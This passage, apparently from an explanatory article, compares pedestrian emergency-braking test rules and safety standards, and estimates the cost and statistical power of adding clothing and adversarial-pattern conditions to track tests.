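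The agency justified the delay by citing preliminary tests in which 2025 model-year cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, had already asked a court in January 2025 to review the rule. The court put the case on hold the following month, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group quoted in Perez (2026), *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, calls the proposed delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users.

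### How the European tests compare

UN Regulation 152 sets minimum performance for automatic emergency braking (AEB) in cars and vans in the EU and many other countries. The EU has required pedestrian AEB in new car models since July 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. Euro NCAP rates cars for buyers, and a poor rating doesn't keep a car off the market. The table gives the protocol for cars Euro NCAP rated from 2023 to 2025, before it introduced a new rating scheme in 2026.

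| | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation 152 | Euro NCAP, 2023 protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed | 10–65 km/h, depending on the scenario | 20–60 km/h | 10–60 km/h in most crossing tests |
| Lighting | Daylight and near-total darkness | Daylight | Daylight, and night in some scenarios |
| Dummy size | Adult, with a child in one daylight scenario | As defined in ISO 19206-2, the standard for pedestrian dummies | Adult and child |
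| Clothing | Black top, blue trousers | Standard dummy clothing | Black top, blue trousers |
| Runs | No set number, and no contact allowed | Two, with one repeat if a run fails | Usually one at each speed step |

The UN regulation demands complete avoidance only at lower speeds. At higher speeds, the car just has to slow down enough before impact.

The American rule is the strictest about failures. VBOX Automotive, which sells test equipment, describes the rule's standard as a "100% single-run pass rate". A car that avoids the dummy 99% of the time would have a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a collision (0.99¹⁰⁰). But none of the three sets of tests varies the dummy's clothing, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that a car can detect a pedestrian wearing reflective strips.

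### Standards for hazards without a fault

Engineers also follow standards for how a company designs a car and argues that it is safe. ISO 26262, the main standard for vehicle electronics, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A detector can miss a pedestrian even when every part works as designed, and ISO 21448 (2022) covers this kind of hazard under the term "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

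Under ISO 21448, engineers look for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun or an unusual coat, that could make the system behave dangerously. They estimate the risk from each, change the design or limit where the system operates, and test the result. They also search for dangerous conditions not yet identified. Reflective strips belong in this analysis, as does a person crossing the road outside a crosswalk, like the woman killed in Tempe. But the standard doesn't specify which clothing to test, and companies largely set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

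ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies the same kind of analysis to AI components. Engineers following it define what a network must do, check whether the training and test data represent the conditions of use, and argue from evidence that the remaining errors are acceptable. To check the data for a pedestrian detector, they might count how many training images show reflective work clothing at night. The document is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

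It is less clear which standard covers a pattern that someone wears to fool a car, because ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. UN Regulation 155 covers those threats, and requires manufacturers in countries that apply it to run a system for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) describes the engineering work in more detail: engineers list what an attacker could damage, trace how an attack might proceed, and rate the risk by combining the severity of the harm with the feasibility of the attack.

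An attacker can mislead a car's sensor with a printed shirt, without touching the car or entering its computers. Regulation 155 doesn't list this threat, though it lists a similar one, in which someone uses a magnet to mislead a sensor on the gearbox. Manufacturers must also consider relevant risks that aren't listed, so a cautious engineer would include the shirt. Another engineer could reasonably argue that the regulation protects electronic components, which the shirt leaves untouched.

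| Document | Reflective work clothing | Pattern worn to fool the car |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Not covered, because nothing is faulty | Not covered, for the same reason |
| ISO 21448 | Covered as a triggering condition | Excluded if treated as a cyber threat |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Covered as a possible cause of AI errors | Relevant to the network's robustness, but no specific test |
| UN Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434 | Not covered, because there is no attacker | Arguably covered, but not named |

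Responsibility for the same shirt can therefore fall to different teams, depending on why someone wears it. A company that analyzes safety and cybersecurity separately could easily leave the shirt out of both analyses.

### The EU AI Act and NIST's taxonomy

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is more explicit, requiring high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which it calls adversarial examples or model evasion. This description fits a shirt optimised against a detector well, but not ordinary reflective clothing, which nobody designed to cause a mistake. However, the article also requires accuracy and general robustness.

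However, Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars. As adopted in 2024, the Act leaves vehicles to their own approval laws, listed in Section B of Annex I, and only a few of its articles apply to products in that section. The Act instead amends the vehicle laws so that the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes certain future vehicle rules. Until such a rule sets out a test, Article 15 doesn't require carmakers to show that their detectors resist a printed pattern.

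The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2025. It sorts them by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It would class the patterned shirt as an *evasion attack*, which takes place after training and aims to make the output wrong, unlike *poisoning*, which corrupts the training data or the model. The taxonomy gives engineers and regulators a shared vocabulary, but it is voluntary and sets no pass mark for cars. Its account of evasion centres on small changes that alter a model's output, so it fits the shirt better than a projected pedestrian, which works because the detector's output stays the same.

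### What 120 conditions would cost

Suppose a regulator wants to add clothing to a track test. It chooses five outfits, four light levels, three speeds and two body sizes:

5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 conditions

Testing each of the 120 conditions five times takes 600 runs. If each run takes ten minutes to set up and drive, the test takes 100 hours. Three of the four light levels might need darkness, so 450 of the runs would have to be done at night. At eight usable hours a night, they would take more than nine nights. This is feasible for one car model but expensive for every model on sale. Testing two crossing directions and both dry and wet roads would multiply the conditions by four, to 480, and the runs to 2,400.

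Even 600 runs, five for each of the 120 conditions, would leave as much uncertainty about each condition as AAA's tests, which used five runs per outfit. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails less than 5% of the time in one condition, testers need 59 runs without a failure, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Testing all 120 conditions this way would take 7,080 runs.

A smaller design can still catch many failures. With 20 well-chosen conditions, testers can cover every pair of values, such as each outfit with each light level and each outfit with each speed. At five runs per condition, that takes 100 runs. This design would expose a car that never brakes for a dummy wearing reflective strips in the dark. But if the car failed only when that dummy was also child-sized, the design would have an even chance of including the failure, because it tests each outfit at each light level in only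 one condition, with one of the two dummy sizes.

Simulation can run all 120 conditions thousands of times, but it includes only the effects that engineers have modelled. Nobody has established why reflective strips made some cars fail. If the cause is the camera's exposure and the simulated camera doesn't reproduce it, the simulated car may brake perfectly. Such details can matter a lot, as they did with worn patterns, where modelling distance more realistically roughly tripled one attack's success. Testers could run the 20 conditions on a track, check whether the simulator predicts the results, and use it for the rest only if it does.

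Data from public roads include real people, clothes and weather, but dangerous combinations are rare. Suppose a fleet records a million encounters with pedestrians at night, one pedestrian in 1,000 wears reflective work clothing, and one encounter in 1,000 requires emergency braking. The recordings would contain about 1,000 people in such clothing but only one emergency involving them. That is too few to measure braking, though engineers could check whether the detector drew a box around each of the 1,000 people. They would have to save footage without relying on the detector to select it, or the data would leave out the people it missed.

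### Should tests include clothing and attacks?

The case for testing ordinary clothing is strong, because people already wear reflective strips and some cars have failed to brake for people wearing them. 110km.ru's *Сотни жизней под угрозой* (2026), citing NHTSA's 2024 analysis, reports that more than three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happened in poor light, when people most need to wear reflective material. The case for testing optimised patterns is weaker.

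In a hypothetical million night-time emergencies, the car fails to stop for 10% of pedestrians in ordinary clothing. One pedestrian in 100 wears reflective clothing that raises the failure rate to 50%, and one in 100,000 wears an optimised pattern that raises it to 90%.

| Cause | People affected | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failure rate of 10%, whatever people wear | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
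| Added by reflective clothing | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Added by optimised patterns | 10 | 8 |

On these figures, lowering the ordinary failure rate from 10% to 9% would prevent more failures than solving both clothing problems. That supports spending money first on basic performance at night, where the 2025 models still fall short. This comparison would change if patterned clothing became fashionable or if attackers began using projections, which can affect every passing car.

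Cost is a serious objection because the existing rule is already in dispute. *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters story on Boursorama, gives NHTSA's estimates of $354 million a year in costs and at least 360 lives saved. VBOX Automotive mentions an industry estimate of $63 billion. Extra track time would be a small part of either figure. Redesigning cars that failed would cost far more, but the test is meant to find those cars.

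Carmakers might also tune their systems to the test. If a rule named one jacket, they could add thousands of pictures of it to the training set without improving detection of other jackets. FMVSS 127 avoids this problem for speed by letting testers choose any value in a range. A rule could similarly let testers choose any garment that meets a published standard for high-visibility workwear. Results would vary more between tests, which is a drawback under a rule that allows no contact.

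A fixed adversarial pattern would be an especially poor test, because a car could pass just by having a different network from the one used to design the pattern. A fair test would need a new pattern for each car, designed with access to its network and printed for a few track runs. Engineers could do most of this work much more cheaply on recorded images, and a regulator could ask for the results without setting a pass mark.

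Tests of false braking would also benefit from more variety. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that truck drivers have complained of automatic braking triggered by the shadows of overpasses. FMVSS 127, which covers lighter vehicles, requires testing away from overhead structures. NHTSA is now asking for data on false braking as part of its proposed delay. Adding a flat picture of a pedestrian to the track would be cheap, but a strict penalty for braking at it could encourage carmakers to make their systems slower to respond to real people. Testers would need to run this test alongside the dummy tests and require the car to pass both.
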